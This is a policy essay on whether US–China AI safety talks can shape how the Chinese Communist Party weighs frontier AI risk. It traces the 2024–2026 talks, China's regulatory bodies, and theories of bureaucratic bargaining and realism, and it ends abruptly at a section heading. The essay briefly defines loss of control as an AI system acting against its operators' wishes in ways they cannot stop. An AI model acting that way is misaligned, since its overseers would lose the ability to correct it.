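# Can US–China AI Safety Talks Influence How the Chinese Communist Party Decides About AI Risk?

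## What is being asked, and what would count as influence?

The United States and China held their first official talks about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in Geneva in May 2024. They held no formal talks for the next two years, until Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume them. The question is whether such talks, and the technical evidence that foreign officials and scientists bring to them, can change what the Chinese Communist Party believes and does about AI risk. "The party" and "Beijing" both refer to the party's leadership and the state bodies that act for it.

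Two American specialists gave opposite answers in the month of the Beijing summit. Chris McGuire, who had led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, wrote in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that a safety dialogue "will not change the perspective of the Chinese government", because fear of falling further behind the United States drives its AI policy. Scott Singer (2026), who co-directs the China AI Initiative at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argued in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that China had begun to invest in AI safety and that the two sides could now agree that the most extreme risks are real.

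McGuire and Singer both want a narrow dialogue on safety, and both reject any deal that trades American chips for Chinese safety promises. McGuire also accepts that talks could build relationships and help prepare for later negotiations. But McGuire asks whether Beijing would sign and keep an agreement that limits its own AI development, while Singer would start with an exchange on how to test models. Both could be right, because talks might teach Chinese officials about a danger without making them willing to slow AI development in response. So the answer depends largely on whether "influence" means changing what officials understand or what they do.

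### Frontier AI and its dangers

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models pose two kinds of danger. One is misuse, especially by non-state actors such as criminals or terrorists, who could use a model for cyberattacks or to make weapons. The other is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot stop or correct. Developers and governments look for both dangers with safety evaluations, which are tests of whether a model has dangerous abilities or behaves dangerously.

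Work on misuse is moving faster than work on loss of control. The Chinese organisation Concordia AI runs its own tests of frontier models, and its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that in early 2026 safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. The diplomacy also began with misuse. In May the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described the coming talks as a way to keep powerful models from non-state actors, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. By September he was also speaking of protocols for AI agents that nobody can control, as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported.

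An AI safety failure in either country can hurt the other. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model whose ability to find software flaws alarmed governments. Singer noted that Mythos and a rival model from OpenAI had found weaknesses that experts had missed for decades, and expected Chinese models to catch up soon. A criminal with such a model can attack a bank in either country, wherever the model was developed. A pathogen would also spread across borders. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing has warned, according to Concordia AI, that one government could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack by the other.

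In May 2026 McGuire estimated that China's models were eight months behind US models and called that a significant margin. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index gives US companies only a narrow lead. The two descriptions are compatible, since eight months is a long time in AI but a short time in most other technologies. McGuire's figure is one analyst's rough estimate and may already be out of date.

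Because the gap is so small, a dangerous ability that appears in an American model will probably appear in a Chinese one within the year, which gives Beijing a reason to listen when Americans describe it. But the small gap also lets Beijing believe it can catch up, and McGuire thinks a government that believes this will not limit itself.

Export controls, the US rules that limit China's access to advanced chips, chipmaking tools and some models, come up in nearly every discussion of this question. McGuire estimated that China would produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as US firms in 2026, so foreign chips matter a great deal to Chinese developers. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* records that Washington eased the rules for Nvidia's H200 chip. Then on 16 November, Washington moved to stop Chinese firms from using stronger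 chips in data centres abroad. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* reports that many of those data centres are in Southeast Asia and that Chinese companies had been renting them to train their models.

### The talks so far

Official talks, which diplomats call Track I, are meetings between governments. In unofficial dialogues, or Track II, scholars, scientists and former officials meet without speaking for their governments. Singer convenes some of these, and so has first-hand knowledge of them as well as a stake in their worth. The official record is short:

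- May 2024, Geneva: the Biden administration and the Chinese government hold their first dialogue on AI.
- Later in 2024: the two countries agree that a human, never an AI, will make any decision to use nuclear weapons.
- 13–15 May 2026, Beijing: Trump and Xi agree to set up a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI.
- 19–20 September 2026, United States: the first round takes place under the two countries' trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported.
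- 25–26 September 2026, Washington and Beijing: after Xi's visit, both governments announce further rounds and a channel for AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.
- November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen on the 19th. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gives the 27th as the date for the next round, with Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng as the two sides' leads.

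### Five steps of influence

Several smaller changes lie between a meeting and a change in what Chinese developers do, and foreigners may bring about some of them without the others. It helps to set them out as a ladder.

1. The subject gets on the agenda. Beijing agrees to discuss a risk with foreign governments. It did so in late 2023, when the two countries announced their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The subjects could include the "risks of advanced AI systems", as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #5* noted. Agreeing to talk costs little, and a government can do it for reasons that have nothing to do with the risk.

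2. Chinese experts and officials change their beliefs. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a long-established foreign policy think tank in Beijing, published an essay on relations with the United States. Its authors drew on the International AI Safety Report, a review by scientists from many countries, to argue that managing the risks of general-purpose AI had become a global issue. They pointed to Mythos as a case in point and warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial trouble, as Concordia AI summarised them. This proves that foreign evidence reached the authors. They may have held the view already and found the report a handy support for it.

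3. The risk enters party or state documents. On 27 November 2025 the information office of the State Council, China's cabinet, released a white paper on arms control that covered the risks of combining AI with chemistry. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* picked out that passage. A white paper of this sort states a position. It obliges no developer to do anything.

4. Binding rules or routine testing follow. Developers have to test for the risk, or a state body does so regularly. A partial example comes from Shanghai and Guangdong, whose governments announced policies in 2023 on large models and on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Concordia AI found provisions in them on model testing and on early warning of risks. Local policies are still some way from a national duty to test. There is a practical obstacle too, on both sides: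 neither government has an institutional set-up that joins the technical capacity to evaluate models with national-security authority, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026). A column by Gilad Abiri, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

5. Beijing accepts costly restraint. This means a safety measure that gives up speed, capability or market share in the AI competition. The example here is hypothetical. A senior Chinese legal scholar has argued that the central government should have the power to pause AI systems that threaten human survival, as Concordia AI reported. A law that created the power would belong with the binding rules of step 4. Costly restraint would begin when Beijing used it to halt a leading Chinese model while American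 companies carried on.

The 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons shows why the word "costly" is needed. It is a real commitment on a serious matter, but it does not limit which models Chinese companies build or how fast they build them. In September 2026, China's foreign ministry publicly dismissed calls to slow frontier models, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

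Beijing need not take these steps in order. Officials can put a phrase about AI risk into a document to please a visiting president, even if nobody in the leadership believes it. They can also come to believe in a danger but write nothing down, for fear of giving a rival an argument. McGuire's prediction is mainly about restraint that requires sacrifice, while Singer's optimism is mainly about beliefs, with testing as the hoped-for next step. For each step, showing that Beijing took it requires different evidence from showing that foreigners contributed to it.

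### Why influence is hard to prove

The party's leaders deliberate in secret and publish no account of what persuaded them. Outsiders can have trouble establishing even what Beijing has agreed to. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that Bessent told CNBC on 20 November 2026, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the meeting contains such an agreement. Chinese state media's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), included only a general remark by Xi that AI should always remain under human control. Xi may well have agreed to more at the meeting, but the public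 evidence for that is one American official's account, which cannot show how firmly Beijing holds the view or where the view came from.

Beijing's public statements serve diplomatic purposes, so they need to be read with caution as evidence of what it thinks about AI risk. When a reporter asked in September whether the new dialogue was enough for governing AI worldwide, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it "integral" to a constructive relationship with the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). A ministry that sees the dialogue this way has a motive to praise it whatever it thinks of the risk. The same month, Trump announced that Xi seemed to like the name "super intelligence" for AI. The ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording" and neither confirmed nor denied the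 rest, Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported. Omissions need the same caution. Beijing's account of the Shenzhen meeting called for cooperation on AI safety but left out the chip restrictions that Washington had announced three days before, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* noted. Beijing had threatened countermeasures over those restrictions on 17 November, so the omission can hardly mean that it had stopped caring about them.

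Both sides may also reach the same view independently. Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, developed its own evaluations for extreme risks, and Singer cites a remark by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that the lab's results resembled Anthropic's. Chinese researchers read American papers, so this could be influence, but competent people testing similar models could equally get similar results on their own. Xiao (2026), in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, sees the two countries starting to converge on the importance of AI safety because the heads of leading laboratories in both now talk openly about preparing for artificial general intelligence, though they may be responding to their own models more than to each other.

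A single event can also affect both governments at the same time. According to ChinaFile, Mythos seems to have frightened American officials into opening the dialogue. Chinese analysts were citing the same model within weeks. If Beijing then tightens its rules on cyber misuse, American diplomats may be tempted to take credit for a change that news of the model had already prompted.

Timing is weak evidence that the talks influenced Beijing, because so much else happened in 2026. Stronger evidence would be a Chinese rule containing a test method or risk threshold that foreigners had proposed at a meeting and that had no earlier Chinese source. Testimony from participants also helps, if they have no reason to exaggerate what the talks achieved. If Beijing gave up an advantage to reduce a risk, that would be good evidence that it takes the risk seriously, since governments seldom do this just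 to be polite. But it would not by itself show that the talks persuaded Beijing, which might have halted a model because of an accident in Hangzhou rather than a warning from Washington.

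## Who decides on AI in China, and how does a foreign idea reach them?

Most of the Chinese officials who meet Americans to discuss AI cannot order a developer to test a model or withhold it. The Foreign Ministry and the Commerce Ministry can take part in talks, but neither can compel China's military, security, industrial and planning bodies to cooperate, as Asia Society points out in its map of the system. So a warning that persuades a negotiator still has to reach people with power over developers and persuade them to use that power.

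### The leaders and the ministries

Xi Jinping and the other members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's seven-person top body, make the final decisions on AI in China. But Xi does not seem to write the rules himself. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, worked back from the finished rules to their origins. He found that Xi sets the direction and serves as the final check, while mid-level officials, academics, journalists and company researchers do most of the work of shaping them.

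A remark by Xi can still help officials who want to work on a subject, because they can then quote him. In 2025 Xi told a Politburo study session that AI could bring unprecedented risks. In a July 2026 speech in Shanghai, he called for risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response, according to *China's Mythos Moment* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. ChinaTalk's Jordan Schneider suspected that Xi meant the speech mainly for a foreign audience.

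Party commissions connect the top leaders to the ministries. The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission oversees the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main AI regulator. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, serves on both this commission and the party's national security commission. The Central Science and Technology Commission coordinates large state programmes in AI, chips and data, and Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang works through it. Cai and Ding are both members of the Standing Committee.

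At least eight bodies below the commissions have some say over AI. Asia Society has mapped their powers, but their aims are partly inferred from their duties.

| Body | Power over AI | What it probably wants |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration (CAC), with the standards committee TC260 | Registers generative AI services, requires security assessments, guides technical standards | AI that does not weaken the party's control of information |
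| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, with the think tank CAICT | Industrial policy and technical standards | A strong AI industry, and standards that companies can meet |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Economic planning, investment, computing infrastructure | Growth and a secure supply of chips |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research funding and innovation policy | Scientific progress, and a say in how research is run |
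| Ministry of State Security, with the think tank CICIR | Intelligence and state security | Protection from foreign spying, hacking and propaganda |
| Ministry of Public Security | Cybercrime and network protection | Secure networks and less crime |
| Foreign Ministry | Represents China in international talks | Steady relations with Washington and a large role in global AI governance |
| People's Liberation Army | Military uses of AI | Military advantage, and no surprises from American AI |

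In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, in an article for a magazine that the CAC publishes. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), Chen described AI as a new strategic battleground among the major powers. He wrote that hostile forces were using it to spread political rumours cheaply and on a large scale, which threatened China's "political, institutional and ideological security". CICIR belongs to the same ministry, and its researchers cited the International AI Safety Report in May. So although the minister writes mostly about hostile forces, the security services have access to foreign research on loss of control.

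The CAC's background is in censorship. Its head, Zhuang Rongwen, also runs the general office of the cyberspace commission and is a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department. The agency's strength is its daily contact with developers. Companies filed 238 generative AI services with it in 2024, up from 64 the year before, according to the Carnegie Endowment's history of Chinese AI policy. If Beijing wanted to require tests for dangerous abilities, it could add them to this filing process.

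The Foreign Ministry lacks the technical staff, rank and budget to direct the other bodies, and relies on outside experts, especially the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University. The army has its own channel to the top leadership. Since 2018 it has kept small groups in cities such as Shenzhen and Xi'an that look for commercial breakthroughs with military uses and can pass assessments up. An American warning about a new model may therefore reach Beijing after the army has assessed the model's military uses.

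### He Lifeng, Ding Xuexiang or Cai Qi

China's choice of lead negotiator affects who hears American evidence first. Before the September round of talks, a source told Reuters that Vice-Premier He Lifeng could lead the Chinese side and that Beijing might consider Ding instead, according to The Korea Times' *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks*. The source did not mention Cai Qi. Asia Society had suggested in June that Cai could become a key player in the process, not that he would lead it.

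Each choice would have sent a different signal. He Lifeng runs trade negotiations with the United States, so with him in charge, AI safety is discussed alongside tariffs and chip controls, and Chinese officials may come to see a safety measure as something to trade. Choosing Ding would have suggested that Beijing saw the dialogue as a matter of technology policy. It would also have sent American evidence straight to the person who coordinates China's AI and chip programmes. Choosing Cai would have suggested that Beijing's concern was the security of the regime. Cai is perhaps Xi's closest confidant, so a warning he believed could reach Xi quickly. But he also enforces ideological discipline, and might see a foreign warning as an attempt at interference.

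In the end, He Lifeng led the Chinese side in New York on 20 September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold economic and trade talks in New York*. Global Times also reported that the Commerce Ministry then announced the AI dialogue along with tariff news. This may be only weak evidence of Beijing's priorities, because He Lifeng is the usual counterpart of US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and protocol made him the expected choice once Washington had put Bessent in charge.

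By contrast, the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the delegation in Geneva in 2024, with support from the science ministry, the NDRC, the CAC and the industry ministry. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* concluded that Beijing saw those talks largely as a way to steady relations with Washington, much like earlier dialogues on climate. The officials who regulate models were not in charge either time.

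### Bargaining between agencies

*Policy Making in China* (1988), by Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg, is the classic account of how Chinese government bodies handle a problem that many of them share. Lieberthal and Oksenberg studied decisions on energy, including the Three Gorges dam on the Yangtze. They found that authority below the top leaders was split among ministries and provinces, many of them equal in rank. One ministry could not give orders to another, so a project moved forward only when its backers negotiated an agreement or a top leader stepped in. Scholars came to call this "fragmented authoritarianism". It is the basis of the bureaucratic model, in which policy results from bargaining among agencies with different interests.

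Andrew Mertha updated the account in a 2009 article, *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0*. Mertha studied disputes over dams in south-west China and found that the bargaining had come to include journalists, campaigners and officials from agencies with little formal say. These policy entrepreneurs, as Mertha called them, promote an idea, look for allies and describe the idea in a way that wins support. In 2003 opponents stopped a dam at Dujiangyan in Sichuan, partly by presenting it as a threat to an irrigation system more than 2,000 years old.

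Under this model, a foreign warning about AI would make progress if some Chinese agency or expert stood to gain by taking it up. Other agencies would then try to weaken the parts that hurt their interests.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI fit this prediction well. In April the CAC published a draft that required training data and outputs to be true and accurate, which no chatbot can guarantee. Scholars held roundtables and suggested softer wording. Baidu, which had released a limited version of its chatbot in March, lobbied quietly for similar changes. The final version, published in July, adopted many of these suggestions. The NDRC, whose main concern is growth, signed it second, ahead of five other bodies. Signature order on a major rule is one measure of influence in China, and the Carnegie Endowment notes that such rankings affect budgets and careers. An agency may therefore want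 to take charge of a new risk for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous it is.

Xi has gathered far more power than the leaders Lieberthal and Oksenberg studied, which should leave less room for bargaining, but bargaining continues. Since the 2022 Party Congress, according to Asia Society, Xi has divided responsibility for AI among several senior leaders rather than putting it under one chain of command. The agencies still check one another, and Xi can settle the disputes they cannot resolve.

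### How an idea becomes a rule

Sheehan describes the making of Chinese AI rules as a "policy funnel" with four layers:

1. Something happens in the real world, such as the spread of a new app or a public scandal.
2. Xi's views and party ideology affect how officials understand it.
3. Scholars, think tanks, journalists and companies argue about what to do, and companies lobby to steer or water down the proposals.
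4. Party and government bodies draft the rule, bargain over it and sign it.

In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) writes that, in practice, ideas move back and forth between the layers. He names the industry ministry's CAICT and the Tsinghua institute as think tanks that feed ideas to the drafters.

Two cases show how much outsiders can change. In 2020 a magazine article described how delivery companies' algorithms pushed riders to rush dangerously. It drew on work by Chinese sociologists and caused a public outcry. Within a year, regulators had added protections for these workers to draft rules originally meant to control which news people see. In the second case, when officials began to worry about deepfakes, the company Tencent promoted the blander term "deep synthesis", and regulators adopted it in the final rule.

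Foreign ideas enter mainly at the third layer. While these rules were taking shape, Chinese academics, companies and state media were discussing a BuzzFeed News deepfake video and New York City's transparency requirements for algorithms. Sheehan thinks this willingness to borrow is a channel for American influence, and that Chinese regulators will take useful ideas from rivals as readily as from friends.

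This evidence calls for caution because Sheehan began with existing rules and traced them backwards, which shows where successful ideas came from but not how many others failed. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* finds that much of the academic debate seems to have little effect on policy. Also, both sets of rules began with the party's fear of losing control over online content. The riders' cause had an angry public behind it and "deep synthesis" had a large company, while a foreign warning about loss of control over AI starts without either kind of support.

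### From Bletchley to a standards document

That warning has nevertheless moved a fair distance along the route Sheehan describes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces much of its progress using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese articles and party documents. A small group of Chinese scientists had worried about advanced AI since the late 2010s, so the concern was not purely foreign, but two events abroad in 2023 made it respectable. Prominent Chinese figures signed an American non-profit's public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, and took part in the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain.

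A few well-connected people in China took up the cause. Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister. Xue Lan of Tsinghua advises the State Council and chairs a national expert committee on AI governance. They are policy entrepreneurs in Mertha's sense, and academics like them are one of the main ways new ideas reach Chinese officials.

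The subject then began to appear in official texts. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of senior party officials that sets economic and social policy for years ahead, called for a system to supervise AI safety. That September TC260 issued an AI Safety Governance Framework under the CAC's guidance, which listed AI escaping human control among its risks, as an extreme scenario. A year later China's national computer emergency response centre brought together research institutes and companies to write a second version, which covered loss of control and misuse at greater length. A working group on AI safety standards followed in early 2026, led by Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Lab.

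In February 2025, Yao, Fu, Xue and others launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which describes itself as China's counterpart to the American and British AI safety institutes. Beijing borrowed the form of the foreign institutes but left out the British institute's most demanding function, testing models. CnAISDA is a network that mainly represents China abroad, although some of its members run their own tests. Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association chiefly because it wanted to take part in global discussions.

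The order of events suggests foreign influence, and the interviews support it. The evidence is still weaker than for "deep synthesis", a term Sheehan could follow from a company into a regulation. Nobody has traced a line on loss of control in the same way. The framework is also a technical document that binds no developer, so this concern has reached only the third step of the ladder of influence, where a risk enters official documents. Around September 2025, Sheehan asked some of the people involved in the framework what the new passages meant. As Sheehan recalled in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, they said that safety was on the agenda but they did not yet know what they thought about it.

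### Where the message gets lost or bent

Officials in any government like to give their superiors welcome news, especially when one leader can make or end their careers. During the Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, for example, local officials exaggerated their harvests because Mao Zedong expected large ones, and the state then took grain that villagers needed to eat.

It is hard to tell which news about AI Xi would welcome. He wants the technology to drive growth, which gives officials a reason to play down its dangers, but he has also warned about the risks, which might lead other officials to exaggerate them. Sheehan heard contradictory accounts of how the bureaucracy reacted to Mythos. Some officials treated it as another cyber problem of a kind they had handled for years, while others seemed badly shaken. Outsiders do not know which of these views reached Xi. Because power is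 so concentrated, a warning that Xi accepts could move every agency at once, but if the few people with regular access to him distort it, hardly anyone can correct them.

Chinese officials can also understand a foreign warning correctly and draw a conclusion its senders did not expect. Chen Yixin's article named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber as grave risks to China's critical information systems, according to an Agence France-Presse report in the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News. Chen clearly understood what such models can do, and he argued that China must become independent in key technologies, including the advanced chips needed to train its own models. He did not mention any danger to human survival or need to slow down, although the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had just called for slower development. Under the bureaucratic model, we would expect this response from a security ministry,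 which looks for an enemy behind a danger.

Limits on contact make such readings harder to correct. Some employees of DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, have reportedly handed over their passports because they know things that could count as state secrets. Chinese authorities have also told leading AI researchers to avoid travel to the United States. As a result, the people who know most about China's best models are among the least able to discuss them with foreigners. The United States is also partly responsible for the lack of contact. Asia Society reports that US officials, including those at the government's model-testing centre, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety experts. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which works on evaluations, is on a US trade blacklist, which would make its participation in talks awkward.

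Beijing's technical advisers have interests of their own. One of ChinaTalk's writers observed that everyone with the expertise to brief the government also has "a horse in the AI race". After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, met both Xi and Premier Li Qiang. Someone like Liang knows far better than any minister what a frontier model can do, and has a lot to lose if the government restricts it. Zhou Bowen has a milder conflict of interest, since Shanghai AI Lab builds models but also does more safety work than most Chinese labs. The leadership therefore gets little disinterested advice, though the advice it gets is not necessarily wrong. A large developer might even exaggerate a danger if strict licensing would keep smaller rivals out. Test results from Chinese labs cannot yet make up for this, because their testing for frontier risks is, in Sheehan's judgement,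 nowhere near the level of American labs'.

### When safety gets its turn

Sheehan has also compared AI with the internet to suggest when Beijing is likely to pay attention. The party's approach to the internet followed a sequence that Sheehan calls "control, harness, govern". It dealt with speech first, and between about 2012 and 2014 it cracked down on popular bloggers and made people legally liable for posts that others had shared 500 times. Once the leaders felt secure, they encouraged online business across the economy with a campaign called Internet Plus. They turned to the side effects only later, with laws on cybersecurity and privacy and then a campaign against the big technology companies.

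AI seems to be following the same course. The rules of 2021 to 2023 on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots were about control. The current AI+ campaign, which promotes AI in factories, hospitals and elsewhere, is about harnessing it. In May 2026 Sheehan thought the governing phase was just beginning, and pointed to an April regulation on human-like AI that deals with addiction and harm to children. If this is right, foreign evidence about frontier risk is arriving at a good time, because officials are starting to look beyond censorship. But only one completed example supports this sequence. Sheehan expects the new phase to include some hard security and cyber problems alongside jobs and other social concerns, and loss of control of AI could end up a low priority.

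In the Carnegie Endowment's history, by contrast, Beijing tightens control when it feels technologically strong and the economy is healthy, and loosens it when it feels behind or growth is weak. Since DeepSeek's breakthrough, China's AI companies have been confident but its economy has been sluggish, so the two conditions favor opposite policies. If this account is right, the governing phase could stall regardless of what foreigners say about the risks.

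The Carnegie account also suggests that demonstrating AI's dangers could backfire. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 convinced Chinese leaders that their companies had fallen behind, and within a year the CAC had softened its rules on generative AI. Mythos was likewise a sign of American strength, as well as a warning about software flaws. If Chinese officials conclude mainly that they are behind, they may again put off safety measures.

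## Would a government that calculates power be moved by evidence of risk?

In the realist model, Beijing calculates its power and security relative to its rivals, and fear of falling behind is central. China's position in the world matters more in this model than bargaining among agencies. A foreign warning about AI would matter only if it changed the leaders' estimate of what makes China stronger or weaker.

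### Realism, in general and in China

John Mearsheimer's *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) gives the starkest version of the general theory, in which great powers try to gain as much power over their rivals as they safely can, whatever kind of government they have. Mearsheimer derives this from five assumptions: no authority stands above states to protect them, every great power can do others some military harm, no state can be sure what another intends, states want above all to survive, and they pursue survival rationally. On this view, a deal that benefits both sides can still be a bad one if the rival gains more. A safety measure that made both countries safer but left China further behind in AI might therefore look to Beijing like a loss.

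Robert Jervis described a milder possibility, the spiral model. According to MIT study notes on his *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, states in this model want only to be secure, but each mistakes the other's precautions for threats and responds with more of its own. Both would gain from limits if each could be sure the other was keeping to them, whereas Mearsheimer's states would use limits mostly to hold a rival back.

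In his article *Chinese Realpolitik* (1996), Thomas Christensen studied how the Chinese government's own analysts saw their country's security, because these analysts knew what decision-makers thought and helped to shape it. Their basic outlook was realpolitik, which judges foreign policy by power and interest more than by moral principle. Christensen found that Beijing departed from this outlook on Japan and Taiwan.

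Alastair Iain Johnston had reached a similar view of a much older China in *Cultural Realism* (1995). He identified the strategic preferences in the ancient Chinese military texts, then checked whether Ming dynasty officials had followed them in dealing with the Mongols. *Relational Strategic Culture, Strategy-Making, and China*, published by The Strategy Bridge, explains that he found two strategic cultures. Officials used one, an idealised set of preferences, to justify their decisions. They acted on the other, which Johnston called "parabellum", after the Latin maxim that whoever wants peace should prepare for war. In this view, conflict is normal and a rival's gain is one's own loss.

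A reader of Johnston would ask how the AI dialogue affects the balance of power between the two countries, and would give little weight to the foreign ministry's statement in May 2026, quoted by Domino Theory, that the dialogue would serve "the progress of human civilization".

### Is losing the race what Beijing fears most?

McGuire applies the realist model to AI to argue against expecting much from safety talks. He argues that Beijing fears falling further behind the United States more than it fears accidents or terrorists. In his view, Beijing sees arms control as a struggle in which the leading power protects its lead, and it uses safety talks to seek technology. He concludes that Beijing will accept limits on its own AI only if structural conditions change, above all the size of the US lead.

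There is good evidence that Beijing fears falling behind. Yu Xiaohui, who heads the industry ministry's think tank CAICT, wrote in the party journal *Qiushi* in May 2026 that Xi regards faster AI development as a strategic question for China. Even the security services treat lagging as a danger in itself. TechRadar's *'New arena for strategic rivalry'* reports that security chief Chen Yixin's September article on AI risks included a "development gap" risk, in which a few major players could cut others off from the AI supply chain and build closed monopolies.

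But Chen put the political rumours of hostile forces first, according to Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). A realist can explain this as a fear of enemies, but it differs from a fear of losing the race. A model that wrote convincing political rumours would worry Chen even if China had built it.

Beijing's advisers also consider the risk from terrorists. In March 2026 Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy published six essays on the misuse of AI by non-state actors, including one on terrorists' use of highly capable language models. The essays followed meetings in Munich with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, so these foreign partners may have influenced the choice of subject. On loss of control, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping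 human control* (The Straits Times, September 2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers were warning about.

Better evidence would be a safety measure that weakened China's position in the race, and one may be coming. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that China is moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed, with access only for approved users. Chinese companies usually release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and these have won them a large following abroad. About 70 percent of the derivative models on the platform Hugging Face build on Chinese ones, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Closing the best models could lose China some of that following. MacCarthy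 connects the move with a fear that the United States could turn such models on Chinese networks, which is a realist motive. The move had not gone very far by the autumn, when the podcast still described open weights as a geopolitical position for China.

McGuire is probably right that Beijing puts competition first, but it could still take the dangers seriously. Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, thinks China does take AI risk seriously and rejects only the idea that its own progress is the problem.

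### Arms control as a struggle

McGuire, who once worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department, expects Beijing to treat any agreement that limits its AI as a form of arms control. He writes that leading strategists in the People's Liberation Army have called arms control a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages, and have argued that the Soviet Union's concessions to Washington contributed to its decline.

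A study in the *Journal of Contemporary China*, summarised in War on the Rocks, supports him on this. It examined a decade of Chinese writing on nuclear arms control and found that many strategists saw American proposals as a trap, meant to lock in US nuclear superiority, undermine China's deterrent and win the moral high ground. Their suspicion had hardened in recent years. But some of China's actual decisions on arms control were more cooperative than these writings would suggest.

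On a rival reading, a state that is behind gains from mutual limits because they also restrain the state that is ahead. Chinese writing on nuclear weapons also contains this idea. Most of the Chinese writers covered in CNA's *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023) argue that China does not need as many warheads as the United States, as long as each side could still hurt the other badly after being attacked. They want the stronger side to refrain from anything that would take this ability away from the weaker side. Otherwise, they say, the weaker side has to build up its arsenal, and an arms race follows.

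Beijing seems to be applying the same rule to AI. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recounts that, before the September talks, a post by the state broadcaster CCTV set out two principles for discussing AI with Washington. The second was that the United States must first prove that any rules work on its own companies. The nuclear comparison is imperfect, though, because a country with enough warheads to retaliate can stop building them, but nobody has identified a level of AI that would be enough for a country whose rival keeps improving.

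Whether a limit on AI development helps the country that is behind depends on its design. Suppose American labs are eight months ahead. If both countries stop work today, China stays behind for as long as the halt lasts. If they agree to cap development at the level American labs have just reached, Chinese labs can keep working and will catch up in about eight months. A government that thought only about power would refuse the halt but consider the cap, provided it could trust the Americans to wait.

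McGuire accepts part of this reading. He expects that Beijing would want negotiations that put even modest limits on American AI if it saw a wide and growing gap and thought American AI profoundly threatened its security. He argues that a country that thinks it can catch up will not accept limits on itself, not that China opposes limits in principle. Whether this applies to China depends on how Beijing sees the gap, which may change from one model release to the next.

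Beijing's dismissal of calls to slow down in September 2026 is weak support for McGuire. The best-known call came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who also backs chip controls and wants to widen the American lead over China, according to Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’*. The party newspaper *Global Times* called his plan to contain China's AI an "unrealistic delusion". Almost any government would turn down a proposal that came with a plan to hold it back. The Trump administration had also rejected slowing down, so Beijing had no mutual limit to accept or refuse.

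### Talks as a way to get technology
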